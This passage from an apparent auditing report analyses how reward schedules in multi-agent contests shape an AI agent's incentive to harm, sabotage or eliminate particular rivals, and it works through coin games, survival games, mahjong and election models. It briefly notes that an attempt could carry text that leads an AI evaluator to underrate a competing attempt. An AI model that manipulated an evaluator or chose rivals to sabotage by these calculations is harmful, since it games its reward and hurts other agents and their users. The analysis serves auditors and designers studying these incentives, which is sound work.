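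The attempts compared in *ArenaRL* are also all bystanders, and the order-change formula applies to them. If an attempt contained text that led the evaluator to underrate the attempt it was compared with, it would gain whenever that changed the result of the comparison.

### When the value is zero

Ignoring ties, harming a rival is worth nothing exactly when the agent's score has no chance of falling between the rival's scores with and without the harm, because the harm then cannot change which of the two ranks higher.

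The agent gains nothing by harming a rival who is already certain to finish behind it. For example, Dee is certain to finish behind Ann if she is 24 coins behind, only 12 remain on the map and nobody can lose coins.

An agent gains nothing from slightly harming a rival who is far ahead, but it gains a lot from eliminating that rival. If Ben leads Ann by 24 with 12 coins left, taking 5 from him leaves him 19 ahead, which is more than Ann can make up. Eliminating him is worth the full 1/3 to her. If an agent can eliminate rivals, an auditor should not assume that a rival who is far ahead is safe from it.

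The value of harming a rival can also be zero when the result is uncertain. Suppose a rival scores 0 if it crashes early and 100 otherwise, while Ann always scores between 40 and 60. Either could finish ahead, but lowering the rival's score by 5 points would not change which one does.

With normal noise, the value is never exactly zero, because any margin is possible, but it can be negligible. If Ben's expected score were 100, taking 5 points from him would be worth about 0.0002 to Ann, while eliminating him would still be worth 0.333. If Dee's expected score were 0, eliminating her would be worth less than 0.0001. Even a very small drawback would deter an agent from harms worth so little.

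### Contests ranked by survival time

Some games rank players by how long they survive. In these games, any living rival may outlast the agent unless something guarantees otherwise. A weak, unarmed player hiding in a corner finishes ahead of a strong player who dies first. If the agent eliminates the weak player, it immediately wins its comparison with that player.

To estimate the size of the effect, suppose each player faces a constant risk of dying, independent of the others, and the contest runs until at most one player is left. Ann would survive for 10 minutes on average, Ben for 20, Cal for 10 and Dee for 2.5. A rival's chance of outlasting Ann is the rival's average survival time divided by the sum of the rival's and Ann's averages. For Dee, that is 2.5/(2.5 + 10), or 1/5.

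| | Ben | Cal | Dee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of outlasting Ann | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| Value of eliminating the rival | 0.222 | 0.167 | 0.067 |
| Value of doubling the rival's risk of dying | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.030 |

Ann gains something from eliminating even Dee, who is likely to die soon anyway. Because the risks are constant, the value of eliminating a rival does not shrink while that rival and Ann are both alive. For Dee, it stays at 0.067. Once Dee is dead, Ann has beaten her and gains nothing by harming her further. In the coin game, by contrast, a large enough lead can make harming a rival worthless before the game ends.

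An agent in danger has more to gain from eliminating a rival. If Ann is wounded and expects to live only one minute, her rivals' chances of outlasting her rise to 20/21, 10/11 and 5/7. Eliminating Dee is now worth 0.238 to her instead of 0.067. Ann has less time to do it, but an auditor should look closely at what agents do when they are about to lose.

A time limit makes the rule for ties important. Suppose all players still alive at the end share the same survival time, and Ann is certain to be one of them. With half credit for ties in a contest of four, she still raises her reward by 1/6 each time she eliminates a rival who would also have reached the end. She would gain 1/3 if a tie counted as a loss, and nothing if it counted as a win.

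*Colosseum RL* (Shmakov, Lanier and colleagues, 2019) includes a game of this kind called Tron. Each player leaves a wall behind it as it moves and tries to make opponents crash by limiting where they can move. The game rounds down the rank of players who crash together, which appears to make a tie count as a loss. If so, an agent about to crash gains nothing against a rival by making it crash at the same moment, whereas it would gain 1/(2(*n* − 1)) if a tie earned half credit.

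The training reward in Tron differs from the ranking. An agent receives 1 for each move it survives, −1 for crashing and 10 for finishing first without a tie. Making the third-placed player crash earlier can raise the fourth-placed player's rank, but it does not by itself raise that player's reward. So the order-change formula applies to the ranking but not to the training reward.

Other survival games reward eliminations directly. In the competitive level of *ROAR* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI models in a multiplayer shooting game, three quarters of the reward is the share of opponents the agent itself defeats, and one quarter is the share of the episode it survives. In a game of four, the agent gets 0.25 for each opponent it defeats, whether or not that opponent would have outlasted it, but does not get the 0.25 if another player eliminates the opponent. A placement reward based on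 survival time instead rewards the agent for outlasting a rival, no matter who eliminated it, so eliminating a rival that would have died before the agent anyway adds nothing.

A direct reward for kills also changes when an agent should fight. *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (2023) notes that, depending on the size of this reward, an agent may do best to survive as long as possible before fighting. Under the placement reward, the agent has a reason to act before the rival outlasts it, but it doesn't have to make the kill itself.

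### Common mistakes

The value of harming a rival depends on how likely the harm is to change the order between that rival and the agent. People sometimes overlook this and treat all rivals as equally valuable targets because each comparison has the same weight, 1/(*n* − 1), but the weight is only what the agent gains if the order changes. In the normal-noise example, taking 5 points from Cal is worth more than three times as much to Ann as taking 5 points from Dee.

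The leader is not always the best target. Under the linear reward, Ben is the better target for elimination and Cal for a harm of 5 points. Targeting the leader fits contests with a single prize. In *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, Chen (2003) found that more able members of an organisation suffer more attacks when only one can win promotion.

The comparison must use the points each rival would lose. Münster allows for "easy victims", contestants who are easier to sabotage than others. Suppose an attack lowers its victim's expected score by 10%, which is 6 points for Ben and 4.8 for Cal. The attack is then worth 0.0496 against Ben and 0.0428 against Cal, so the agent now gains more by attacking Ben, the leader.

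Another mistake is to use win rates in place of order-change probabilities. Ben finishes ahead of Ann in 76% of contests, and Cal does in 44%. Those figures give the value to Ann of eliminating each rival, but not the value of a smaller harm. A rival who beats her 99% or 1% of the time is a poor target for a 1-point harm, because the harm is unlikely to change their order.

Win rates are still useful if the auditor has a model of the noise. *Introduction to Ranking* (Rasmussen, 2016) explains the method behind TrueSkill, which estimates players' skills from their results. The method adds normal noise to the difference between two players' skills, and the sign of the result determines the winner. The auditor can invert this kind of model to calculate the gap between two players from their win rate. If Ben beats Ann 76% of the time, he leads her by 0.71 standard deviations of the score difference.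 To value a 5-point harm, the auditor must also know how many points make up one standard deviation. If it is 14.14 points, the harm reduces Ben's lead from 0.71 to 0.35 standard deviations, and the rest of the calculation is the same as before.

Finally, the formula covers only the change in the victim's score, but on a shared map, harming one rival often changes other scores too. Suppose Ann stops Ben from collecting 5 coins, and Cal collects them instead. Ann gains 0.0407 from the comparison with Ben. But Cal's expected score rises to 53, and his chance of finishing ahead of her rises from 0.4438 to 0.5840, so she loses 0.0467 from the comparison with Cal. Overall, she loses 0.0060 by harming Ben.

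An attack can also raise the attacker's own score. Suppose Cal has been stealing from Ann, and a single attack lowers his score by 5 points and saves her 2. Her expected score rises to 52, which improves her chances against all three rivals. The attack is then worth 0.0821 instead of 0.0445, and the extra 0.0376 is the own-score effect.

In both cases the auditor should recalculate the agent's chance against every rival, using everyone's scores after the harm, and add up the changes. The sum is exact even when one event moves several scores together. If an attack takes 5 points from each of Ann's rivals and leaves her own score alone, its value is 0.0407 + 0.0445 + 0.0134 = 0.0986.

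## How winner-take-all and other prize schedules change the target

Under the linear placement reward, passing a rival is worth the same anywhere in the order. When the gaps between prizes differ, the gain depends on which two places the agent and the rival are competing for, and that depends on where everyone else finishes. A designer who changes only the prizes can therefore change which rival an agent gains most by harming.

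### The prize-gap rule

Let *v*ₖ be the prize for place *k*, and let *d*ₖ = *v*ₖ − *v*ₖ₊₁ be the gap between that prize and the next one down. Suppose that, leaving rival *j* aside, exactly *k* − 1 rivals finish ahead of the agent. The agent and *j* are then competing for places *k* and *k* + 1. If a harm moves *j* from ahead of the agent to behind it, the agent climbs from place *k* + 1 to place *k* and gains *d*ₖ. Averaging over luck gives

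value of harming *j* = the sum, over *k* from 1 to *n* − 1, of *d*ₖ × P(*k* − 1 other rivals finish ahead of the agent, and the harm changes the order of the agent and *j*).

When every gap is 1/(*n* − 1), the probabilities add up to the order-change probability, which gives the formula for the linear reward again.

The same rule follows from an equation in Giebe and Gürtler (2024), in *Player strength and effort in contests*, who study how hard people work in contests with any prize schedule. A player's place is 1 plus the number of rivals who do better, and that number has no simple formula when many rivals have different chances. Giebe and Gürtler therefore separate one rival from the rest. Let *b* be the player's chance of beating that rival, for a given score of the player's own. Then

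P(place *k*) = *b* × P(*k* − 1 others ahead) + (1 − *b*) × P(*k* − 2 others ahead).

The expected reward is the sum, over all places, of each prize times the probability of finishing in that place. When *k* − 1 others are ahead, a harm that raises *b* makes the agent more likely to finish in place *k* instead of place *k* + 1, so the weight on P(*k* − 1 others ahead) is *d*ₖ, the gap between those two prizes.

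The rule uses the chance that two things happen together. An auditor can multiply their separate chances only if they are independent, and the agent's own luck often links them. Suppose Ann plays Ben and Cal for a single prize of 1, and she has a good day half the time. Each rival independently has a 0.2 chance of beating her on a good day and a 0.8 chance on a bad day. If a harm to Ben works only on her good days, and then stops him from ever beating her, it raises her expected prize by 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08. Multiplying the average chance that the harm puts Ben behind her, 0.1, by Cal's average chance of finishing behind her, 0.5, would give only 0.05.

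### The same harm under different schedules

To keep the chances independent, let Ann's score be fixed. Ben, Cal and Dee finish above her with independent probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1.

Ann and Ben compete for first and second place if Cal and Dee both finish below Ann, which has probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. They compete for third and fourth if Cal and Dee both finish above her, which has probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The remaining 0.50 is the probability that they compete for second and third. The same steps give the other rows.

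| Ann's opponent | Chance they compete for 1st and 2nd | For 2nd and 3rd | For 3rd and 4th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Cal | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| Dee | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Suppose Ann can cut one rival's chance of finishing above her by 0.1. Under a winner-take-all reward, only the top gap counts, so she gains 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045 by harming Ben. Under a last-place penalty, only the bottom gap counts. The next table also includes a schedule that pays 1 to each of the top two players and 0 to the others, so only the middle gap counts.

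| Rival harmed | Linear | Winner-take-all | Top two win | Last-place penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.033 | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.005 |
| Cal | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.058 | 0.006 |
| Dee | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.050 | 0.030 |

Each schedule gives Ann a different order of targets, although the harm and the players are the same. The linear column is the average of the other three, because the linear reward consists of three gaps of 1/3. An auditor can value a harm under any other schedule by multiplying each single-gap value by that schedule's corresponding gap and adding the results. The schedules pay out different totals (1 under winner-take-all, 2 under linear and 3 under the last-place penalty), so the table is a better guide to whom Ann will harm than to how much harm each schedule causes.

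In the winner-take-all column, an equal cut in probability is always worth more against a rival who is more likely to beat the agent. Let *p*ⱼ be rival *j*'s chance of beating the agent. Cutting *p*ⱼ by 0.1 is worth 0.1 times the product of (1 − *p*) over all the other rivals, which equals 0.1 × P(agent wins)/(1 − *p*ⱼ). Under the last-place penalty, the same cut is worth 0.1 × P(agent comes last)/*p*ⱼ, which is largest for the rival with the lowest *p*ⱼ.

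If Ben is certain to finish above Ann, she gains nothing from harming Cal or Dee under the winner-take-all reward, but she still gains 0.033 from harming either one under the linear reward. Under the last-place penalty, her gain from harming Cal rises from 0.006 to 0.010 and her gain from harming Dee rises from 0.030 to 0.050, because she has one fewer rival who might come last in her place.

If Dee is sure to finish below Ann, Ann cannot come last, so a last-place penalty gives her no reason to harm anyone. Under the linear reward, she would still gain 0.033 by harming Ben or Cal.

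### Taking points instead of chances

An attack usually takes points from a rival, and losing the same number of points changes some rivals' chances more than others'. Suppose Ann always scores 50. Ben, Cal and Dee's scores are normally distributed, with means of about 52.5, 50 and 37.2 and a standard deviation of 10, so their chances of beating her are the same as before. The table shows what Ann gains by taking one point from each.

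| | Ben | Cal | Dee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-change probability | 0.0391 | 0.0398 | 0.0164 |
| Value under linear | 0.0130 | 0.0133 | 0.0055 |
| Value under winner-take-all | 0.0176 | 0.0143 | 0.0033 |
| Value under last-place penalty | 0.0020 | 0.0024 | 0.0049 |

Ann's best target is now Cal under the linear reward, Ben under winner-take-all and Dee under the last-place penalty.

For a small harm, the three rules have a compact form. Let *f*ⱼ be the density of rival *j*'s score at Ann's score, and let *F*ⱼ be the chance that *j* scores below her. Taking *h* points from *j* changes their order with probability *h* × *f*ⱼ, so

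linear: *h* × *f*ⱼ / (*n* − 1)

winner-take-all: *h* × (*f*ⱼ/*F*ⱼ) × P(agent wins)

last-place penalty: *h* × (*f*ⱼ/(1 − *F*ⱼ)) × P(agent comes last).

The last factor in each line is the same for every target, so Ann only has to compare *f*, *f*/*F* or *f*/(1 − *F*). Statisticians call *f*/*F* the reversed hazard rate and *f*/(1 − *F*) the hazard rate.

Giebe and Gürtler define strength by these two rates. In their model, a player's output is effort plus luck, and a stronger player's luck has a lower hazard rate and a higher reversed hazard rate. If all the rivals make the same effort, an agent in a winner-take-all contest therefore gains most from a small harm to the strongest rival, and an agent facing a last-place penalty gains most from a small harm to the weakest. This is true at every score the agent might get, so it is also true on average when its score is uncertain.

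Giebe and Gürtler's own results concern effort. Stronger players work harder than weaker ones when only first place wins a prize, and less hard when everyone except the last receives the same prize. When several players win identical prizes, players of middling strength may work hardest. Giebe and Gürtler point out that organisers have different goals. The organiser of a research competition may need only the best project, and so should motivate the strongest entrants. A firm whose staff handle sensitive data may care more that its weakest workers avoid mistakes. A last-place penalty would suit that firm, but it would also give workers the most to gain from sabotaging their weakest colleague.

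### Harming two rivals

Prize gaps also determine whether one harm makes the next more attractive. Suppose Ann can eliminate Ben, Cal or both.

Under the linear reward, eliminating Ben is worth 0.6/3 = 0.200 and eliminating Cal is worth 0.5/3 = 0.167. Eliminating both is worth the sum, 0.367.

Under winner-take-all, Ann starts with a 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18 chance of winning. Eliminating Ben raises it to 0.45, eliminating Cal raises it to 0.36, and eliminating both raises it to 0.90. Under the last-place penalty, she starts with a 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.03 chance of coming last, and eliminating any one rival reduces that chance to zero.

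| Rivals eliminated | Linear | Winner-take-all | Last-place penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben only | 0.200 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Cal only | 0.167 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Sum of the two rows above | 0.367 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Ben and Cal together | 0.367 | 0.72 | 0.03 |

Once Ben is out, eliminating Cal is worth 0.45 under winner-take-all instead of 0.18. Under the last-place penalty it is worth nothing, because Ann is already safe, so she has a reason to eliminate one rival and then stop. Eliminating Dee would also be worth 0.03, so she should pick whichever of the three is easiest to remove.

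Suppose Ben and Cal would both have beaten Ann, and *k* − 1 others are also ahead of her, so she is in place *k* + 2. Removing either man alone gains her *d*ₖ₊₁, while removing both gains her *d*ₖ₊₁ + *d*ₖ. The joint gain therefore exceeds the sum of the separate gains by *d*ₖ − *d*ₖ₊₁. This difference is positive when the gaps get larger towards the top, so the two harms reinforce each other. It is negative when the gaps get larger towards the bottom, so the harms partly cancel.

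Under winner-take-all, if Ben and Cal were both certain to beat Ann, eliminating only one of them would be worth nothing to her, but eliminating both would be worth 0.9. An auditor who values one harm at a time would conclude that she has no reason to attack anyone. An agent that learns by trial and error might also miss the opportunity, since the first elimination earns no reward by itself, but an agent that plans ahead could find it.

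### Attacks in election campaigns

An election for a single office is a winner-take-all contest in which candidates can harm rivals through negative advertising. In *Modeling Negative Campaigning*, Skaperdas and Grofman (1995) reached three main conclusions about plurality elections, where the candidate with the most votes wins. With two candidates, the front-runner campaigns more positively and less negatively than the opponent. With three, a candidate who is far behind and acts mainly as a spoiler runs only a positive campaign. In any three-candidate race, no candidate attacks the weaker of their two opponents, so every attack is either by or against the front-runner.

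The last conclusion agrees with the winner-take-all column, where Ann gains most by harming the rival most likely to beat her. But it holds only when there is one office. If the four players were candidates for two seats, the prize would drop only between second and third place. Ann would then gain most by attacking Cal, who is neither the strongest nor the weakest, if each attack cut the rival's chance of beating her by the same amount.

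Richman (2020), in *Victory by the Weakest*, presents a model that he says "upends all three conclusions". It builds on the truel, a duel with three participants. In his example, three gunmen hit their targets with probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. They shoot simultaneously in each of two rounds, and each wants to be the only survivor. In the first round, each aims at his more accurate opponent because he would rather face the less accurate one in the second. The best shot survives the first round only if both opponents miss, which has probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The second best survives it with probability 0.1, and the worst is certain to survive it because nobody shoots at him.

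In Richman's campaign model, three candidates each start with some support and a budget. They decide simultaneously whether to spend the budget on promoting themselves or on attacking one opponent, and the candidate with the most support at the end wins. Richman shows that the candidate who starts in third place can win in equilibrium while the two leaders attack each other.

A numerical case makes the logic easier to follow. Let the candidates start with support of 90, 80 and 60 and budgets of 90, 80 and 50. One unit of budget either adds one unit of support to the candidate who spends it or removes one from an opponent. If the two leaders attack each other and the third candidate runs a positive campaign, their final support is 10, −10 and 110. Neither leader can win by changing strategy alone:

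| Change of strategy | Final support (1st, 2nd, 3rd candidate) | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| First promotes itself | 100, 80, 110 | Third |
| First attacks third | 10, 80, 20 | Second |
| Second promotes itself | 90, 70, 110 | Third |
| Second attacks third | 90, −10, 30 | First |

Richman's argument gives little reason to abandon the conclusion about weaker opponents. In all three types of equilibrium he lists, candidates attack only the stronger of their two opponents, as Skaperdas and Grofman predicted. His equilibria involve three candidates, so they cannot overturn a conclusion about races between two. He does find cases where the third-placed candidate wins by attacking the leader, but that candidate has a real chance of winning, whereas Skaperdas and Grofman describe a spoiler who is far behind.

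The leaders in the numerical case also gain nothing by attacking each other. Each loses whatever it does, so it is indifferent about attacking. The equilibrium shows that mutual attacks can let a weaker candidate win, but the value of harming a rival cannot explain why the leaders would attack.

### When the underdog is the better target

Huang and colleagues let the prize gaps vary in a model with three contestants, who differ in how burdensome they find effort. Each contestant chooses how hard to work and how much to sabotage each opponent. A unit of work raises the contestant's own output by one unit, and a unit of sabotage lowers the victim's output by one unit. Luck has the same distribution for everyone. The prizes are *W*₁, *W*₂ and *W*₃.

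Their equation A.5 gives a contestant's expected prize before costs. In words, it starts from the middle prize, adds the upper gap times the chance of finishing first, and subtracts the lower gap times the chance of finishing last:

*W*₂ + (*W*₁ − *W*₂) × P(first) − (*W*₂ − *W*₃) × P(last).

For a given value of the contestant's own luck, let *a* and *b* be the chances of beating each opponent. Then P(first) = *ab* and P(last) = (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). If both gaps equal *d*, the expected prize becomes

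*W*₂ + *d* × [*ab* − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)] = *W*₂ + *d* × (*a* + *b* − 1) = *W*₃ + *d* × *a* + *d* × *b*.

The product *ab* cancels, leaving the last prize plus one term for each opponent. Averaging over the contestant's luck turns *a* and *b* into the overall chances of beating each opponent, so the general equation reduces to the pairwise sum.

If the gaps differ, the product *ab* remains, and raising *a* is worth the upper gap times *b* plus the lower gap times (1 − *b*). This is the prize-gap rule for three players. Beating one opponent earns the contestant the upper gap if they also beat the other, and the lower gap if they don't.

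Huang and colleagues use the equation to determine whether a contestant should sabotage the favourite (the opponent with the higher expected output) or the underdog (the one with the lower). With a single prize for first place, the favourite is the better target if the reversed hazard rate of luck falls as luck improves. If first and second place receive the same prize and third receives less, the underdog is the better target if the hazard rate rises as luck improves. Normally distributed luck meets both conditions.

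Between these two extremes, the better target depends on the ratio of the gaps. When noise meets both conditions, moving a unit of sabotage from the underdog to the favourite raises the chance of finishing first but also the chance of finishing last. The favourite is therefore the better target only if the upper gap is large enough relative to the lower one. Suppose Ann, with her fixed score of 50, faces only Ben and Dee. She gains more by taking a point from Ben unless the lower gap is more than about 4.8 times the upper gap. Beyond that, Dee is the better target, despite having only a 10% chance of beating Ann, because avoiding last place matters so much to her.

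Huang and colleagues also state results for intermediate schedules that depend on whether the density of luck rises or falls. Those proofs use the comparison of densities that fails at the edge of the range, so the single-prize and last-place results are more reliable.

The choice of target affects who wins once every contestant responds to the others. In a winner-take-all contest, rivals mainly sabotage the favourite until that contestant is no longer ahead, and then they have a reason to attack someone else. For three contestants, Huang and colleagues find equilibria where everyone attacks both opponents and all have the same chance of winning. In their calculation, each contestant sabotages half as much as it works. If the three put in 6, 5 and 4 units of work, they carry out 7.5 units of sabotage in total. The most able contestant loses 3.5 units of output, the next loses 2.5 and the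 weakest loses 1.5, leaving each with an expected output of 2.5.

This kind of equilibrium requires contestants of fairly similar ability. In the same calculation, the weakest contestant's work must exceed a fifth of the other two contestants' combined work. If the three do 10, 9 and 3 units of work, for example, equal outputs would require negative sabotage against the weakest.

Münster also finds that sabotage evens out the chances of promotion, because everyone directs it at their most dangerous rival. In his model, contestants who work harder suffer more sabotage, which he suggests might explain why psychologists sometimes find that victims of workplace mobbing are overachievers. In their survey, Chowdhury and Gürtler conclude that contestants aim most sabotage at the ablest player. Both Münster's model and their basic model have a single winner's prize, so the same pattern may not hold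 for other prize schedules.

If the lower gap is large enough, Huang and colleagues find a different equilibrium, in which each contestant attacks only one opponent. The two abler contestants both attack the weakest, the weakest attacks the middle one, and nobody attacks the ablest. This makes it easier to identify the best contestant, so Huang and colleagues recommend considering several prizes instead of one. But it harms the weakest contestant, who now has two attackers, and a designer who cares about peaceful behaviour as well as finding the best player should count that as a drawback.

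### Rank points in online mahjong

Tenhou, a Japanese website for four-player mahjong, uses a schedule with very uneven gaps. Players gain or lose rank points after each game according to their place, and they move up or down a level based on their points. Experienced players hold levels called dan, from 1 to 10. Third place earns nothing, and the loss for fourth place rises from 90 points at 4 dan to 180 at 10 dan. *Suphx* and Fandom's *Tenhou game instructions* list the same losses.

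The rewards for first and second place need more care. The table of rank points in *Suphx* gives 50 and 20 for Tenhou's expert room, where its agent played, but its formula for a player's long-run level implies 75 and 30. If *n*₁, *n*₂ and *n*₄ are the numbers of games finished first, second and fourth, the formula is

stable rank = (5*n*₁ + 2*n*₂)/*n*₄ − 2.

A player at level *L* dan loses 15 × (*L* + 2) points for finishing fourth. The formula gives the stable rank, the level at which these losses offset the gains, if first place earns 75 points and second earns 30. The agent finished first in 29.3% of its games, second in 27.5% and fourth in 18.7%, which gives a stable rank of 8.78. *Suphx* reports 8.74, and rounding can explain the difference. Rewards of 50 and 20 would give only 5.18, so the figures below use 75 and 30.

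| Prize gap, in rank points | At 4 dan | At 10 dan |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 2nd | 45 | 45 |
| 2nd to 3rd | 30 | 30 |
| 3rd to 4th | 90 | 180 |

At 10 dan, avoiding last place is worth four times as much as turning second place into first. A promotion changes the gaps between a player's placement rewards, so the value of harming a given rival can change even if everyone plays as before.

Suppose Ann, in the earlier example, is a 10-dan player with these gaps and can cut one rival's chance of finishing above her by 0.1. Harming Ben or Cal is worth about 4.4 rank points. Harming Dee is worth 0.1 × (45 × 0.20 + 30 × 0.50 + 180 × 0.30) = 7.8, although she is the least likely to finish above Ann. If the harm instead takes one point from a rival's score, as in the example with normal noise, the values are 1.73 for Ben, 1.77 for Cal and 1.28 for Dee. A schedule that mostly punishes last place therefore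 does not always make the weakest rival the best target, because a small loss of points rarely changes whether someone so far behind finishes above Ann.

In mahjong, a player who wins on a discarded tile takes points from the player who discarded it. If the winner drew the tile instead, all three opponents lose points. The winner's own score rises in both cases, so these harms always include an own-score effect.

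The agent in *Suphx*, which learned from the whole-game reward, finished fourth less often than a group of top human players (18.7% against 20.5%) and first slightly more often (29.3% against 28.0%). *Suphx* calls the low rate of fourth places the key to a high stable rank. In one last-round example, the agent needed more than 12,000 points to escape fourth place. A version that adapted its strategy to the hand it was dealt gave up an easy but smaller win, risked playing for a larger one, and succeeded.

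These results do not isolate the effect of the prize schedule, because the agent also had better training methods than earlier programs. They also provide little evidence about which rival it preferred to harm, because it followed a fixed rule for claiming wins instead of learning when to claim them. It claimed every available win, except in the last round if winning would still leave it in last place. It therefore could not pass up points from one opponent to take them from another.

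*深層強化学習を用いた麻雀AI に関する研究*, a University of Tokyo poster by 大神, 天野 and 鶴岡, directly compares mahjong agents trained under different prize schedules. The researchers observed that existing agents specialise in online mahjong and are poorly suited to professional rules, which award different points for each place. They built a model that predicts an agent's chance of finishing in each place, then multiplied those chances by the points under each set of rules to get a training reward. The agent trained on online points finished fourth less often, while the one trained on professional points finished first more often. The poster doesn't give the size of either change, but both are in the direction expected from the prize gaps. An auditor should therefore retest an agent when the prizes change, even if the rules for scoring points during play stay the same.

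## Absolute-score and score-difference rewards

A designer can also base the reward on scores instead of places. An agent gains nothing by harming a bystander rival under an absolute-score reward, but under a score-difference reward it gains by harming any rival, including one that is certain to finish last.

### When only the agent's own score counts

Suppose Ann receives one point of reward for each coin she collects, while Ben collects coins on an island she can't reach. Ann collects the same number of coins whether Ben is unharmed, loses one coin or is eliminated, so harming him is worth exactly zero to her in every run of the contest. This assumes that nobody treats Ann differently afterwards. If Ben was keeping a thief busy, Ann would lose coins by eliminating him.

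Under an absolute-score reward, an agent gains from harming a rival when the harm protects its own points or frees up new ones. In the earlier example where Cal stole from Ann, one attack cost him 5 coins and saved her 2, so it raised her reward by 2, regardless of how much Cal lost. Ann can also gain by removing a competitor for resources. If three players would split 90 coins equally and she eliminates one of them at the start, the remaining two get 45 each instead of 30, so she gains 15.

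The reward formula therefore doesn't determine whether agents have a reason to fight. Song, Wojcicki and colleagues (2019), in *Arena*, a toolkit for building multi-agent games, call a reward isolated if no other agent's behaviour can affect it. One point per coin is isolated when every player has a separate island, but not when they share a map. They call a reward competitive if no agent can change the total that all the agents receive. Their examples are rewarding each agent for its share of a resource that always runs out, and rewarding agents by order of death. Both are competitive, but they give Ann different reasons to harm Dee. Ann gains in the resource game only if some of Dee's share reaches her, but when order of death counts, she gains whenever Dee would have outlived her.

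A rival can even be useful. *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* describes how driving close behind another car reduces both drag and downforce. The lower drag can make the following car quicker at Monza, a fast circuit, but the loss of downforce makes it slower at Bahrain, which has many corners. A driver rewarded only for their own race time would therefore gain at Bahrain if the car just ahead disappeared, but might lose at Monza.

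Agents can damage their rivals even when they have no reason to harm them. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) tested racing drones that had learned to fly fast without observing opponents. When four copies of the same policy raced, they all chose the same line, and the probability of a collision at the first gate was 85%. An auditor who finds damage under an absolute-score reward should check whether the agent could see its rivals before looking for an incentive to harm them.

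### The own-score effect and the comparison effect

Under a placement reward, harming a rival can raise the agent's expected reward in two ways at once. The comparison effect is the change in the agent's expected reward when the rivals' scores change and its own score stays the same. The own-score effect is the rest of the change in expected reward that the harm causes.

In a three-player contest, Ann and Ben pick coins in the same orchard, while Cal is a bystander on his own island. Ann and Ben each have an expected score of 50, and Cal has 54. Each score has the same normal noise as before, with a standard deviation of 10. Ann can block Ben's path for a while, which makes him lose 6 coins. She picks 4 of them, and nobody picks the other 2.

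| | No harm | Ben loses 6 | Ann also gains 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Ann beats Ben | 0.500 | 0.664 | 0.760 |
| Chance that Ann beats Cal | 0.389 | 0.389 | 0.500 |
| Ann's expected linear reward | 0.444 | 0.526 | 0.630 |

The comparison effect is 0.526 − 0.444 = 0.082, and the own-score effect is 0.630 − 0.526 = 0.104. Blocking Ben is worth 0.186 in total. More than half of the own-score effect comes from Ann's better chances against Cal, whom she did not harm, because her 4 extra coins help her against every rival.

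The order of the two steps slightly changes the size of each effect but not their total. If we gave Ann her 4 coins before taking Ben's 6, the own-score effect would be 0.111 and the comparison effect 0.074. Starting with Ben's loss is more useful to an auditor, because the comparison effect then equals what the same loss would be worth if Ben were a bystander.

Changing to an absolute-score reward would remove the comparison effect, but Ann would still gain 4 coins by blocking Ben. To remove that motive too, the designer would have to change the game, for example by giving each player a separate orchard.

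### When the margin counts

We can write the score-difference reward as a sum over rivals, like the linear placement reward:

*D*ᵢ = *S*ᵢ − (the sum of *S*ⱼ over every rival *j*)/(*n* − 1) = (the sum of (*S*ᵢ − *S*ⱼ) over every rival *j*)/(*n* − 1).

Each term is now a margin instead of a win or a loss. If rival *j* loses *h* points and no other score changes, the agent's reward rises by

*h*/(*n* − 1).

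This formula contains no probabilities, so the value of a lost point doesn't depend on the players' positions, the amount of luck or the time left. In the orchard example, where *n* is 3, blocking Ben is worth 4 + 6/2 = 7 points to Ann. The own-score effect is 4 and the comparison effect is 3, whichever we calculate first.

Score-difference rewards differ most from placement rewards when the order is settled. Once Dee is too far behind to catch Ann, removing 5 of Dee's coins is worth nothing to Ann under the linear placement reward. Under a score-difference reward in a contest of four, it is worth 5/3, and so is removing 5 coins from a leader Ann can't catch.

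The next table uses the earlier contest of four, in which Ann expects to score 50. A player eliminated at the start is assumed to score 0. The two rewards use different units, so values are comparable only within a row.

| | Ben | Cal | Dee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 60 | 48 | 30 |
| Taking 5 points: linear placement | 0.0407 | 0.0445 | 0.0134 |
| Taking 5 points: score difference | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
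| Elimination: linear placement | 0.2534 | 0.1479 | 0.0262 |
| Elimination: score difference | 20 | 16 | 10 |

Eliminating Dee is worth half as much as eliminating Ben under the score-difference reward, but only about a tenth as much under the placement reward. Later in the contest, if eliminated players keep their coins, the value of eliminating a rival depends only on how many more coins that rival would have collected. A slow starter who is now collecting quickly can be a better target than a leader with no coins left to collect.

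The code again has to keep eliminated players in the calculation. In the report's first example, with final scores of 60, 48, 30 and 6, Ann's score-difference reward was 32. If the code deletes Dee from the average, Ann's reward falls to 21, and if it deletes Ben, her reward rises to 42. Ann would then have a reason to keep her weakest rival in the game and eliminate her strongest, which the designer probably did not intend.

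### Hamilton and spite in small populations

The weight 1/(*n* − 1) has a history in evolutionary biology. Biologists wanted to know whether natural selection could favour spite, which is behaviour that harms both the animal responsible and another animal. Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2001) recount in *Spite* that W. D. Hamilton at first thought it could not. In 1970 he showed that selection can favour spite if the victim is negatively related to the attacker, meaning less likely to share the attacker's genes than a random member of the population.

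Hamilton also suggested measuring relatedness against the whole population, including the attacker. The attacker is identical to itself, which pulls the average similarity up, so everyone else falls below it. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, work out the size of the effect. Let *Q* be the attacker's genetic similarity to each of the others in a population of *N*. Its average similarity to the whole population is

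*M* = 1/*N* + *Q*(*N* − 1)/*N*,

and its relatedness to a victim is

(*Q* − *M*)/(1 − *M*) = −1/(*N* − 1).

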